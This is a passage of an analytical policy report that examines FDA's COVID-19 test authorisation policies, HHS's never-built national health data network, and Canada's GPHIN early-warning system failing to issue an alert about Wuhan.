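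They also had to decide whether the kit's design or its manufacture was at fault, since a design fault would have required CDC to seek authorisation for a new test. FDA's official concluded that the design was sound, but CDC's later research found a design fault in N3. Laboratories that had trouble only with N3 could solve the problem by dropping it, whatever the cause. With a rule agreed in advance for dropping a component, they would not have had to wait for a diagnosis. The six laboratories that had trouble with N1 would still have needed new kits.

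### Whether other laboratories were ready

FDA's best defence is its statement to GAO that no developer other than CDC submitted a clinical validation dataset until the end of February. If other laboratories had no tests ready, lifting the requirement on 10 February would have achieved little.

The emergency use authorisation (EUA) process discouraged applications. Many laboratories did not know they could apply. The FDA's template for tests of this kind was 30 pages before the agency cut it to nine, and until February the agency wanted applications on paper. One developer told the inspector general's office that before 29 February "the obstacles were so high that we could not apply".

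Samples were also scarce. In the inspector general's survey, 173 of the 226 developers who tried to obtain validation material found it at least somewhat challenging, and most developers had little access to any until mid- or late March. FDA learned of the shortage in mid-February. On 29 February, it said it would accept fewer patient samples and more "contrived" ones, which are human specimens with viral material added. It eventually authorised 59 tests on that kind of evidence. Laboratories faced two obstacles through most of February, and FDA eased both on the same day.

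Seven laboratories told FDA within a week of the change that they would start testing, and 65 had done so by late March. Making the change on 10 February would probably have added only a handful of laboratories that month. That would still have been a large addition, because just seven public health laboratories were using CDC's kit.

### What loosening the rules cost

FDA issued five notification policies in the spring of 2020. They allowed a developer to start using or selling a test after validating it and notifying FDA, or a state to take over supervision of its laboratories.

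| Date | Who could go ahead | What they had to do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29 February | Qualified laboratories, with diagnostic tests they had developed | Apply for an EUA within 15 business days |
| 16 March | Companies, with diagnostic tests | Apply for an EUA within 15 business days |
| 16 March | Any developer, with antibody tests | Nothing, if they supplied certain information with the test |
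| 16 March (12 March in New York) | Qualified laboratories under their state's supervision | Nothing, once the state had notified FDA |
| 4 May | Companies, with antibody tests | Apply for an EUA within 10 business days |

By 11 May, 245 laboratories had notified FDA under the February policy, but some of their tests were poor. Of the seven laboratories that came forward in the first week, one withdrew its test because of contamination, and three had problems with design or validation. FDA found design or validation problems in 82 of the first 125 EUA requests from laboratories. That does not mean two-thirds of the tests gave wrong results. FDA worked with the laboratories to correct the faults and ultimately refused only a few requests, but patients may have received false results in the weeks or months before a correction.

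Companies largely ignored the March policy for diagnostic tests. One developer explained that insurers would not pay for its test without an EUA, and an authorised test also qualified for protection from legal claims. Companies therefore had reason to seek review even when FDA did not require it first.

FDA's policy for antibody tests was the real failure. These tests detect antibodies in the blood, which show that a person has had the disease, but they cannot diagnose a current infection. FDA wanted to keep its reviewers for diagnostic tests and thought antibody tests would mainly serve research, so it did not require an EUA. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market. Some performed badly, and others were falsely marketed as able to diagnose COVID-19 or as FDA-approved.

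FDA reversed the policy on 4 May. It had already arranged for the National Cancer Institute to test the products independently. By early 2021, FDA had found that two-thirds of the EUA requests for the antibody tests the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data, and by July it had removed 268 commercial antibody tests from the list of those it would tolerate. Jeff Shuren, who ran FDA's device centre, and Timothy Stenzel wrote that year that in hindsight they would not have allowed antibody tests onto the market without review.

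Loose rules did more damage here because a positive result from an imperfect test is less reliable when few of the people tested have had the disease. Suppose 10,000 people take a test with 95 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity. If 1 per cent of them have had the disease, the test finds 95 of those 100 but also gives 990 false positives, so 91 per cent of its positive results are wrong. If 20 per cent have the disease, as might happen among sick patients in a bad outbreak, it gives 1,900 true positives and 800 false ones, so 30 per cent are wrong. An imperfect diagnostic test can therefore help a doctor with a ward full of sick patients, but a test with the same accuracy is nearly useless for telling healthy people whether they have had a rare disease. People who wrongly believe they are immune may also take more risks.

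In February 2020 few Americans with a cough had COVID-19, so poor diagnostic tests would also have produced many false positives. But laboratories can retest a positive sample, and many patients would otherwise have had no test. On balance, the February policy was right but came too late, and the March policy on antibody tests was a mistake.

FDA was also slow to tighten the rules again. Officials told GAO that by the autumn of 2020, with nearly 300 tests authorised, they thought the risks of unreviewed tests had begun to outweigh the benefits. They did not start phasing out the policy until November 2021. At the end of September 2021, FDA had authorised 412 tests and was tolerating another 370 it had not reviewed, and it did not know how many of the 370 were in use. One commercial antibody test had stayed on the list for 359 days before FDA declined to authorise it.

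FDA's reviewers could not keep up with EUA requests. The division that reviews tests for infections normally handles about 100 applications a year, but from March 2020 it received more than 100 EUA requests a month. FDA increased the staff working on them from 60 to 180 within a year, yet the average review took 65 days by December 2021. FDA had initially reviewed every request regardless of quality, and one lead reviewer estimated that 80 per cent needed revision. The agency began setting priorities informally in May 2020 but did not finalise the policy until October.

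The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Improving the FDA* argues that FDA was too slow to authorise rapid tests during the pandemic, and that getting tests out sooner need not sacrifice safety. Among other changes, it recommends requiring FDA to report officially on the harm caused by its delayed decisions. That would fill a gap, because FDA can count the faulty tests that reached the market, but nobody has a comparable count of infections that went undetected because a usable test was waiting for review. The inspector general's office could not say how much harm the faulty tests did either.

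### What FDA has changed since

FDA applied part of the lesson in 2022, when mpox spread in the United States. It again let some laboratories use unreviewed tests, but it restricted antibody tests to qualified laboratories at academic medical centres, which could use them only in direct patient care and alongside other tests. That May, it had also signed an agreement with CDC and laboratory associations that let it communicate directly with the people doing the testing.

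FDA's *Consideration of Enforcement Policies for In Vitro Diagnostic Tests* (2025) sets out how the agency would decide when to start and stop tolerating unreviewed tests in a declared emergency. FDA would weigh the need for testing, the benefits and risks, the availability of authorised alternatives, and safeguards such as a manufacturer's experience. GAO had asked in 2022 for the conditions under which FDA would begin and end such a policy, but the guidance lists considerations and sets no trigger. An official who learned that the country's only authorised test was failing would therefore have good grounds to act but no deadline.

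FDA has also tried to settle in advance what evidence it will want. Its 2025 draft guidance, *Validation of Certain In Vitro Diagnostic Devices for Emerging Pathogens*, covered tests for new pathogens, including those offered without an EUA. FDA has since finalised the guidance and reduced the number of analytical tests it asks developers to run, according to *FDA slashes number of analytical tests for IVDs used in public health* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

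Independent testing can ease the trade-off between speed and quality, because a government laboratory can check products while their makers prepare to sell them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) now runs such a programme. According to Newsroom America's *NIH Program Enables First FDA Authorization of Point-of-Care Test for Active Syphilis* (2026), the programme evaluated a Roche test that distinguishes syphilis, herpes and mpox from a single swab in about 15 minutes, and FDA granted the test an EUA on 20 November 2026. But NIH and Roche had signed their agreement in 2024, so the case is weak evidence of how fast the programme could work in an emergency.

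The inspector general's office made six recommendations in 2022, and FDA agreed with all of them. The office's tracker now lists four as implemented, two of them only in March 2026. The office closed the other two in September 2025, though they had not been implemented. One was to prepare application templates before the next new pathogen appears, and the other was to build an online system for submitting and tracking EUA requests. The templates were among the cheapest preparations on the list, and FDA officials had named them as a key lesson of the pandemic.

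One of the four implemented recommendations dealt with the lack of a fallback. Under it, FDA was to study whether the government could contract with test manufacturers before an emergency, validate all emergency tests itself, and certify laboratories in advance so that they could start without an EUA. FDA was then to adopt whatever proved feasible. The recommendation's closure does not show that any manufacturer is now on standby.

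The emergency use authorisations for COVID-19 tests will end when the declaration supporting them terminates on 26 December 2026, according to FDA. The HHS Secretary determined in June 2026 that the circumstances justifying emergency use no longer existed.

The largest change came in March 2025, when a federal district court in Texas struck down FDA's rule requiring review of laboratory-developed tests, holding that they are not medical devices. HHS had barred FDA in August 2020 from requiring such review without a formal rule, then reversed itself in November 2021. FDA issued the rule in May 2024. FDA did not appeal the court's ruling, and in September 2025 it restored the regulation's earlier text. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the ruling removes most if not all of these tests from FDA's control.

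If the ruling in *ACLA v. FDA* applies in an emergency, FDA could not require a hospital laboratory to obtain an EUA for its own test, as it did in February 2020. FDA would still regulate kits that one organisation sends to others, such as CDC's, and test components and some software, according to Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026).

A bill that Representative Neal Dunn introduced in May 2026 would make the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which already certifies laboratories, mainly responsible for laboratory-developed tests, and would keep requirements for test validity. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), which represents about 3,100 laboratory professionals, told that agency in September that laboratories should meet or exceed its existing standards and stay free to develop tests quickly. Under present law,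 laboratories could probably start testing sooner in the next outbreak than they did in 2020, but FDA would have much less power to stop them if their tests were poor.

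## The US health data network ordered in 2006 and never built

In February 2020 FDA officials learned from news reports that few public health laboratories were running CDC's test. Congress had tried to prevent that kind of surprise in December 2006, when it gave HHS two years to set up a national electronic network through which hospitals, laboratories and health departments would share data in near real time, so that officials could detect a dangerous outbreak early. Congress repeated the order in 2013 and 2019, but HHS has never built the network.

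### What Congress ordered

The order, now in the U.S. Code, requires HHS to link existing state and federal systems so that they can exchange data and use what they receive, a property called interoperability. The network must take in standardised data from health departments, hospitals, pharmacies, poison control centres, clinical laboratories and systems that monitor animal diseases. State, local and tribal agencies must be able to see the shared data at the same time as federal officials.

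Each version of the law set one deadline for a plan and another for the network. The dates below come from the U.S. Code and from GAO's *COVID-19 Pandemic Lessons Highlight Need for Public Health Situational Awareness Network* (2022).

| Law | Plan due | Network due | What HHS produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | 16 June 2007 | 19 December 2008 | No plan by December 2010 |
| March 2013 | 9 September 2013 | 13 March 2015 | A strategy in May 2014 and an implementation plan in September 2015 |
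| June 2019 | 24 December 2020 | 30 September 2023 | No new plan by March 2022 |

The network deadlines passed under three presidents. HHS assigned the strategy to its preparedness office, which the 2006 law had created and which is now the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). Nicole Lurie, who later faulted her successors' response to COVID-19, ran that office when the 2015 deadline passed. The implementation plan arrived six months after the network was due. In 2017 GAO found that the plan left out some of the required work and had no measurable steps for tracking the rest. By May 2021 ASPR officials considered both the strategy and the plan out of date.

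KFF Health News' *Congress Told HHS to Set Up a Health Data Network in 2006* quotes GAO's Jennifer Franks on HHS's failure to build the network: "Three laws later, they have not received any penalties."

### GAO's 2022 review

GAO examined HHS's progress between November 2020 and June 2022 by comparing the department's grants, standards and plans with the 2019 act and interviewing its officials. In late 2021 it also surveyed health officials in the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. Officials from 39 states, the District and three territories responded (77 per cent). They were rating their own difficulties nearly two years into the pandemic, so their answers are weaker evidence than the comparison of HHS's documents with the law.

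GAO assessed 12 requirements. HHS had met one of them in full.

| Requirement of the 2019 act | Due | Status in March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt technical and reporting standards | 24 June 2020 | Met |
| Fund integrated alert and surveillance systems | No date | Partly met |
| Plan how agencies will share information quickly and securely | No date | Not met |
| Build the network | 30 September 2023 | Not met |
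| Coordinate with other federal agencies | No date | Not met |
| Hold a public meeting with experts | 21 December 2019 | Not met |
| Apply the standards to the network and define its minimum data | No date | Not met |
| Send Congress a strategy and implementation plan | 24 December 2020 | Not met |
| Review the data the network carries | 24 June 2021 | Not met |
| Write a budget plan | 24 June 2021 | Not met |
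| Consult the National Biodefense Science Board | No date | Not met |
| Meet periodically with the Director of National Intelligence | No date | Not met |

HHS's record is a little better than the table suggests. The network was not yet due when GAO marked it as unmet, and nobody could review the data of a network that did not exist. The pandemic is also a reasonable excuse for missing the deadlines of late 2020 and 2021. But the public meeting was due ten days before CDC learned of the outbreak in Wuhan, and HHS had still not held it more than two years later.

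The one partly met requirement brought funding but no network. CDC funded several surveillance systems, including its programme for tracking emergency department visits, which received $23 million a year, but it did not make the money conditional on those systems being able to exchange data.

GAO attributed the lack of progress partly to HHS never putting one division in charge. ASPR, CDC and the department's chief information officer shared the work, and officials were often unsure who should answer the auditors' questions. When KFF Health News reporters asked about the network, ASPR referred them to CDC, which referred them to HHS.

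Leadership was probably only one of the problems. The officials and data specialists interviewed by KFF Health News also mentioned a lack of money, the difficulty of the task and disagreement about which data an emergency requires. Lauren Knieser, who worked at ASPR under Presidents Obama and Trump, said that ten people asked to describe the network would probably give ten different answers. This makes the missed public meeting more serious, because it was meant to settle what the network was for.

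### HHS Protect and the open recommendations

HHS officials argued to GAO that two existing efforts at least partly satisfied the law. In April 2020 HHS had launched HHS Protect, a platform that combines COVID-19 data from government agencies and commercial sources. CDC had also begun a Data Modernization Initiative to upgrade federal and state systems. The officials said that such a network has to be built in stages, and that HHS could extend the COVID-19 systems to other threats if it had the money.

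GAO replied that the law requires federal, state, local and tribal agencies to share information simultaneously, and HHS Protect did not allow this. Representatives of public health organisations told the auditors they had not known the platform existed, or that they could see only summaries. They could not get all the data they needed on vaccine allocations in their own areas. Some hospitals had to report the same data to HHS Protect that they were already sending to their state or local health department, and one hospital employee worked only on this reporting.

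GAO's reading of the law is the better one. HHS Protect gave federal officials information they had lacked, but it mostly sent data up to them, and it started after the virus had spread across the country, too late to give early warning.

GAO made 12 recommendations, asking HHS to name a lead division, define its duties, set a deadline for its work plan and collect the lessons of COVID-19 from the states. HHS agreed with ten and said it was reviewing the other two. In February 2023 it told GAO that ASPR and CDC were "co-leads" but that no single document set out their roles. Two years later it was writing an action plan, which was still unfinished in February 2026 and had no confirmed completion date. At that point all 12 recommendations were still open. GAO reported in July 2026 that "several" had not been implemented as of June, so it is unclear whether HHS had completed any since February.

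### What officials could not see in early 2020

Granville Vance Public Health, which serves two rural counties in North Carolina, had to type each COVID-19 case into five data systems. One was decades old and another consisted of Excel spreadsheets. The agency's director, Lisa Macon Harrison, told KFF Health News that her staff watched the morning television news to find out what other levels of government were doing.

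State health departments had similar trouble. According to GAO, one official described faxing documents, copying them and sending them by car. Another state's disease surveillance system could handle only about 100 users at a time. In GAO's survey, 41 of the 43 jurisdictions that responded already had some system for collecting data that could help with early detection, but of the 41 that rated the problem of incompatible systems, 39 called it a challenge.

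The Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative think tank, complained in September that CDC's data came from more than 3,000 public health offices under differing state rules and might arrive in real time, monthly or never. States also reported case counts inconsistently, which made it hard for CDC to compare states, according to GAO's *Public Health Emergencies*. Late data are especially misleading early in an epidemic, when a week's delay can hide four-fifths of the cases.

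Erik Dahl writes in Just Security that nobody in the government was prepared to put the available information together, so Johns Hopkins University built the dashboard that tracked the pandemic. Federal officials also came to depend on outside data. One state complained to GAO that HHS was compiling reports from a university's unstandardized web data instead of the states' own figures.

GAO concluded that the network could have provided vital information for a timely response. That is probably true of the pandemic as a whole, but less so of February 2020. A network can only share data on cases that have been detected, and the shortage of working tests helps explain why CDC's surveillance missed at least half of the early arrivals. Better links between systems would have helped most where data already existed, and might have shown within days, for instance, that most laboratories with CDC's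 test kit were reporting no results.

### The power to compel reporting

Even a well-built network would depend on states choosing to send it data. According to CDC's *Public Health Data Authority*, the agency has no general legal power to make states, counties or hospitals report data. State and local laws determine which diseases doctors and laboratories must report, and to whom. A report usually goes from a doctor or laboratory to the local health department, then to the state, which can pass it on to CDC. Each year CDC and an association of state epidemiologists agree on a list of diseases that states should report to CDC, but reporting is voluntary.

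When the COVID-19 emergency ended in May 2023, HHS lost its express authority to require laboratories to report COVID-19 test data. States no longer had to report vaccinations, and hospitals reported weekly instead of daily, according to Digital Health Insights. Rochelle Walensky, then the CDC director, had warned about these losses in December 2022.

Walensky repeatedly asked Congress for lasting authority to collect state data on disease surveillance, testing, hospital admissions and deaths, according to Roll Call's *CDC moves forward on data-sharing — without Congress* (2024). CDC argues that a single federal standard would reduce the burden on hospitals, which now face rules that vary by state, and would let states see outbreaks approaching from across their borders. Representative Lauren Underwood and Senator Tim Kaine introduced a bill to grant broad powers, but Congress instead passed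 limited provisions in the December 2022 spending law.

That same law renewed the order for the network and told HHS to hold another public meeting. But Congress was not prepared to give HHS more power to collect data for the network. The law removed a clause that had let the Secretary add other data sources, and added one stating that the order does not change the Secretary's authority over the types of data the department may receive.

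Opponents had practical and political objections. The Health Innovation Alliance (2022), a health technology group, said CDC should not receive sweeping new powers as a reward for what the agency itself had called a failure. In June 2023 Morgan Griffith, the Republican who chaired a House oversight subcommittee, said CDC's requests would not move forward until the agency cooperated fully with Congress, according to Roll Call.

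The federal government had introduced new systems at bad times for state and local officials. In late 2020 it told Alabama to use a new system for tracking COVID-19 vaccines, although the state already used a CDC system to manage vaccine supplies. Karen Landers, the state health department's chief medical officer, told KFF Health News that the switch probably slowed her staff. Local departments could access the new system only through their states and had trouble seeing where vaccines were going in their communities. State privacy laws are another complication because they often govern how agencies may exchange health data.

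A law requiring states to share data probably would not have helped much by itself in 2020. A state that moved its records by fax and car could not have sent them in real time, whatever the law required. The four problems GAO's respondents most often rated as challenging were IT staffing, incompatible systems, inadequate technology and unclear federal guidance. Unwillingness to share was not among them, although state officials may be unlikely to report it.

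The federal government also has the intermediate option of making data reporting a condition of grants. Under the U.S. Code, a state that wants a grant to improve its surveillance must agree to send HHS anonymised data, which HHS specifies in consultation with the state. Any system the state buys with the money must meet federal standards. States would remain free to refuse such grants, and the money would pay for the equipment that makes reporting possible. The grants are less useful in the first weeks of an outbreak, because HHS must first award them and states must install the systems.

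### Money and progress since the pandemic

Congress provided roughly $900 million for CDC's Data Modernization Initiative between 2020 and 2021, according to figures that representatives of a public health organisation gave GAO. The same organisation estimated that modernising state, local, territorial and tribal systems would cost $7.8 billion over five years. The 2019 preparedness law lapsed in September 2023. The order to build the network is still law, but Congress authorised funding for it and related work, at $136.8 million a year, only for fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

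HHS told GAO in April 2023 that it needed more money to finish the work. A year later Walensky's successor, Mandy Cohen, announced a two-year data strategy that she said required neither new money nor new law. It relied on hospitals and health departments agreeing to use common standards. Under the same voluntary approach, more than 11,000 health care facilities had adopted electronic case reporting in 2023 at CDC's request, Roll Call reported. Their systems send disease reports to health departments automatically from patients' records. But CDC (2024) was still asking Congress for more resources and authority, including for data, in November 2024.

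By 2026 CDC was receiving near real-time records from more than 85 per cent of non-federal emergency departments, and weekly data from about 1,500 sites that test sewage for viruses, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026). CDC uses statistical models to estimate current cases from late and incomplete reports. GAO described these systems but did not evaluate how complete or capable they are. CDC officials said they still depend on doctors who phone the health department about unusual patients, and that these calls can arrive sooner than the electronic data. In June 2026 health experts warned that existing and proposed federal cuts could weaken surveillance, according to Axios' *Infectious disease threats test public health* (2026).

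### Human and animal disease

About three-quarters of emerging infectious diseases can spread between animals and people, so the network was also meant to carry animal data. CDC shares surveillance with the Department of Agriculture, which tracks disease in livestock, and the Department of the Interior, which tracks it in wildlife.

These agencies can work together. When H5N1 bird flu infected dairy cattle, CDC used the Department of Agriculture's findings to decide where to look for human cases. It watched emergency department records in the affected areas and, when flu-like illness rose, asked state or local officials to investigate. CDC confirmed 71 human cases in the United States from April 2024 to March 2026.

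The 18 experts GAO brought together in spring 2025 said such cooperation is inconsistent because nobody has the authority to direct surveillance across agencies. In 2024 the government had created a One Health Coordination Unit, led jointly by CDC, Agriculture and Interior. The unit planned a working group on shared surveillance needs but paused it because of competing priorities, including the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals. GAO reported a pause only in the working group, although an HSToday opinion article, *FEMA's New Administrator Could Help Close the Biological Preparedness Gap*, describes the whole One Health effort as paused.

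Farmers also have reason to withhold data, since news of an infected herd can cost them sales. When bird flu infects poultry, the Department of Agriculture pays farmers for the birds it destroys but not for those already killed by the disease, so farmers gain by reporting early. The experts suggested extending these payments to dairy farms but acknowledged that compensating for cattle could strain the programme's budget.

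They also proposed a federated data system, in which each agency keeps control of its own records and lets others analyse them without sending everything to a central database. This could ease states' privacy concerns. CDC says its current data platform already works this way.

The experts did not settle where a group with authority over all these agencies should sit. A White House group would have more power to direct the agencies and their money, but one inside a department would be better protected from a change of president.

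## Canada's early warning network that issued no alert

While HHS was missing its deadlines for a national data network, Canada had a working system for spotting outbreaks abroad. The Public Health Agency of Canada, which leads the federal response to infectious disease, runs the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), a small team that searches world news for signs of health threats. Its analysts found the outbreak in Wuhan on 30 December 2019, as early as any comparable system did. They included it in a daily report for Canadian officials, but the agency never issued an alert, which is the only warning the network sends to subscribers abroad.

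Two reviews examined why the network issued no alert. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Pandemic Preparedness, Surveillance, and Border Control Measures* (March 2021) covers the agency's preparations and its first months of response. The health minister, Patty Hajdu, also appointed an independent panel after The Globe and Mail ran a series of articles on the network's decline. The External Review Panel's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (February 2021) presents its preliminary findings. The panel's three members, Bloodworth, Breton and Gully, made 36 recommendations in the *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (July 2021).

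### What the network scans and sends out

The idea for GPHIN dates from 1994, when Ronald St. John, a Canadian health official, followed news coverage of a plague outbreak in the Indian city of Surat and saw the need for a system to monitor the media online. Canada's health department and WHO built a prototype in 1997. At the time, WHO could act only on what governments officially told it. The network's work on SARS in 2003 contributed to new International Health Regulations, which let WHO question a government about unofficial reports. GPHIN now supplies about a fifth of the material in WHO's system for monitoring open sources, according to the External Review Panel.

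Software collects about 7,000 articles a day, 84 per cent of them from Factiva, Dow Jones's news database. It flags duplicates, translates foreign articles and scores each one for relevance to filter out results such as "Bieber Fever" along a concert tour. Analysts read about half of the articles, roughly 3,500, and publish 1,000 to 1,500 of them in a database that subscribers can search. In early 2021 there were 11 analysts, working in nine languages (counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately). They covered weekdays from 6 am to midnight and Sundays from 2 pm, which left nobody on duty for 38 hours every weekend.

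The daily report goes out at 8.30 am and normally summarises five to ten articles for just under 500 readers, all in Canada. An alert is an unscheduled email with a single article about an event outside Canada. In November 2020, alerts went to 982 people, more than half of them abroad. Neither the report nor the alerts include a risk assessment, which is the job of other parts of the agency.

The criteria for an alert come from the International Health Regulations. Analysts ask whether an event is unusual, whether its impact is serious, and whether it threatens to spread across borders or disrupt travel and trade.

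### How the alerts dried up

| Year | Alerts issued |
|---|---|
| 2009 (H1N1 influenza) | 887 |
| 2013 (H7N9 bird flu) | 198 |
| Most other years to 2018 | 21 to 90 |
| 2019 | 1 |
| 2020 | 2 |

The network issued only one alert in 2019, in May, about an Ebola-like illness in Uganda. Its next alert came in August 2020, about a tick-borne virus in China.

The drop followed a change in how alerts were approved. Analysts could issue them on their own authority until 2018, when the agency began requiring approval from senior managers, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada. The agency did not tell subscribers, who had no way of knowing that a lack of alerts no longer meant there was no threat. Bloodworth and colleagues date the change to early 2019 and write that approval went up to a vice president.

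The panel found no written decision, only emails from early April 2019 in which analysts and managers discussed a pending change. It concluded in its interim report that "some form of direction was given to pause" alerts, but it could not establish who gave it, when or why. The slowdown seems to have begun before those emails. The agency issued no alerts in the first four months of 2019, when even its slowest pace from 2015 to 2018 would have produced about seven. That fits better with the auditors' earlier date, or with an unwritten order to stop.

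Managers had reasons for caution. The External Review Panel heard several times that senior leaders feared readers would take an alert as the Canadian government's official position on events in another country. Others thought some alerts were premature. The name made this worse, because WHO guidance since 2014 has reserved "alert" for verified and assessed events, and GPHIN's alerts are only partly verified. Foreign subscribers also did not receive the daily report, so they got no correction when an alert turned out to be false.

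The agency could have dealt with most of this with a disclaimer and a follow-up email. Instead it added a layer of sign-off, as the CDC did with much of its own science and guidance, and gave the decision to managers who did not always understand the alerts. Some of those directly above the network could not tell the panel what alerts were for or who received them. The panel also learned of three recent alerts that analysts had recommended but managers had not issued. New information had undercut one, and local health authorities had already reported the event behind another. A director general stopped the third without giving a reason.

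The network's capability had also been declining. Bloodworth and colleagues put its staff at the equivalent of 16.4 full-time posts in 2010–11 and 10.9 in 2019–20. Its technical adviser left in 2017, and the agency did not hire another. Engineers at the National Research Council, which had rebuilt the software, made hundreds of fixes and improvements after autumn 2018, but by 2021 the agency had not installed any of them on the live system. The agency blamed a delayed move to new servers and then the pandemic, but the panel doubted that these could explain a delay of more than two years.

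The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN)* (2021), a briefing note for the minister, nevertheless said that the network had continued without cuts to its team or budget. This was more accurate about the budget than about the team. Estimated spending was C$2.8 million in 2019–20, up from C$2.3 million ten years earlier.

Canada's international score reflected none of this. In 2018 an evaluation for WHO gave the country the highest possible mark for surveillance and described GPHIN as the foundation of early warning worldwide. Like the ranking that put the United States first for preparedness, the evaluation was a poor guide to what would happen in an emergency.

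### The Wuhan signal

At 10.30 pm Ottawa time on 30 December 2019, the analyst on duty found a report of a pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan. The next morning's daily report cited articles from Agence France-Presse and the South China Morning Post. The network issues no daily report on public holidays, so on 1 January its managers circulated a special report on the outbreak.

The agency's president, Tina Namiesniowski, and the Chief Public Health Officer, Theresa Tam, acted on it shortly after 9 am. Namiesniowski informed the minister's office and senior officials elsewhere in government. Tam wrote to the provincial and territorial chief medical officers on 2 January, and the next day the agency asked WHO for more information.

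The panel found no evidence that GPHIN could have detected the outbreak sooner. BlueDot, a private Canadian company, and ProMED, a network run largely by volunteers, detected it the same day GPHIN did. GPHIN's analysts later reviewed months of earlier articles and found nothing they had missed.

The agency issued no alert when a cluster of pneumonia cases with no known cause was reported, although the cluster clearly met its criteria. It also issued none when the virus left China or when it reached Canada. Officials told the Office of the Auditor General of Canada that an alert was unnecessary because other international sources had already shared the news, and confirmed that the analysts had not proposed one.

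No manager blocked an alert about Wuhan, because nobody proposed one that night. The change in sign-off may still have led analysts to stop asking, since they had seen one alert go out in a year. Bloodworth and colleagues call the change's effect on the team "corrosive", but they also say analysts at times resisted reasonable changes. Neither review established why nobody proposed an alert.

The argument that others had already spread the news is weak even under the agency's later rules. A written procedure from autumn 2020 allows analysts to withhold an alert if WHO has already verified the event, but WHO did not post its first notice about Wuhan, on a secure site for governments, until 5 January.

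### Five risk assessments

The agency activated its emergency response plan on 15 January. Its guidance then called for a pandemic risk assessment, which would forecast how likely the disease was to become a pandemic and how much harm it would do in Canada. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that the agency never produced one. Instead, the agency made five rapid assessments, using a 24-hour method that was still being piloted and that nobody had formally evaluated or approved. The method rates the risk at one moment and should prompt a fuller study if there is cause for concern. The first four assessments rated the overall impact as low.

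| Date (2020) | What happened | Agency's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | WHO raises its assessment of global risk to very high | Low |
| 11 March | WHO declares a pandemic | Low |
| 12 March | Provincial and territorial officials call for aggressive measures, including mandatory quarantine for travellers; Canada has 138 confirmed cases | Low |
| 15 March | Tam asks for a higher rating | Low |
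| 16 March | The fifth assessment appears; Canada has 401 confirmed cases | High |

"Low" was arguably the right rating for current risk, which was all the method assessed. In February, with a handful of cases in the country, the average Canadian was unlikely to catch the virus on any given day. But when cases grow exponentially, the daily risk stays small until shortly before it becomes very large. Canada's confirmed cases doubled about every 2.6 days between 12 and 16 March, although wider testing may account for some of the increase. A method based only on current risk cannot give much warning of such growth.

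The minutes of the agency's two main response committees contain little discussion of the rating. Namiesniowski's successor, Iain Stewart, defended the agency before Members of Parliament on 20 April 2021 (Standing Committee on Public Accounts, *Evidence*, 2021). He called the assessments a learning process and conceded that, on border measures, "there was delay, I think, in recognizing the need".

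The delay mattered most for quarantine. On 13 March the government urged Canadians abroad to come home, but the agency had no plan for a nationwide quarantine and could not make one compulsory until 25 March. About 1.7 million travellers entered the country in those 12 days, and the government could only ask them to isolate themselves. The low rating was only one cause. Under Canada's pandemic guidance, border restrictions were of doubtful use, WHO had advised against them at the end of January, and Canadian law required the government to consider every reasonable alternative first. But a forecast in February would have given officials a reason to start planning a quarantine before they needed it.

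### Untested plans and unfinished agreements

Canada's main plan for coordinating the federal, provincial and territorial response dated from 2017. The governments had never completed an exercise to test it, although after H1N1 both the agency's own review and a Senate committee had called for regular testing. They had scheduled a large simulation of an influenza pandemic for 2020. Two other plans, for the federal health departments, were last updated in 2013 and 2016, even though the 2016 plan was due for review every two years.

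The 2017 plan was still useful. It set up a committee of the country's chief public health officers, which met twice a week from late January and approved common guidance. Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, told the Standing Committee on Public Accounts that the pandemic had almost served as the plan's live test. An exercise would have shown the gaps with far less harm, and it was due to test the system for sharing data, among other things.

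Federal auditors had reported problems with that system in 1999, 2002 and 2008. By 2016 an agreement on sharing infectious disease data was in force across the country, but it set no deadlines and the governments had not finished its annexes. One of these would have committed them to report basic facts such as a patient's symptoms and whether the patient had gone to hospital. The United States, by comparison, never built the data network it had ordered.

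Provinces and territories agreed in February 2020 to report each COVID-19 case within 24 hours, but did so for only 4 per cent of cases up to June. The agency eventually received almost all the forms it expected, but only 10 per cent of them included symptoms, the date of onset and risk factors. Its staff then copied and pasted the files from one system to another.

Hogan said she was "discouraged" that the agency had left known problems unresolved for so long. Her deputy, Hayes, told another committee that the main lesson of the pandemic audits was to deal with outdated systems and practices before an emergency (Hayes, 2022, *Pandemic Preparedness, Surveillance, and Border Control Measures*).

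### Would an alert have changed anything?

The agency formally replied to the auditors that GPHIN "performed its key function of providing early warning within Canada". The evidence largely supports that, since the agency's leaders were telling the rest of the government about Wuhan within 35 hours of the first signal.

However, the documents the panel saw show that those leaders acted on the special report of 1 January, not on the daily report from the day before, which included Wuhan as one item among several. That is modest evidence for Hogan's view that an alert, unlike a daily report, makes people stop and investigate. If an alert had gone out on the night of 30 December, they might have responded a day and a half earlier.

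An extra day and a half of warning would probably have changed little in Canada, because Tam and her colleagues knew about the outbreak on 1 January and the agency still rated the risk as low more than ten weeks later. At the April 2021 hearing, Taylor Bachrach, a Member of Parliament, compared the agency's failure, particularly its risk assessments, to a fire alarm that stayed silent in a house full of smoke until Tam set it off by hand in mid-March.

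The effect an alert would have had abroad is harder to judge. Stewart told the Standing Committee on Public Accounts that an alert would not have changed the Canadian government's response. Hogan replied that it might have changed other countries' responses, and so reduced the threat to Canada, but that "no one will really know". The argument is weak for the United States, because the CDC learned of the outbreak on 31 December without a Canadian alert. ProMED's mailing list has nearly 80,000 subscribers, about 80 times as many as received GPHIN's alerts. An alert would have mattered most to a government that paid more attention to GPHIN than to other networks, and neither review identifies one.

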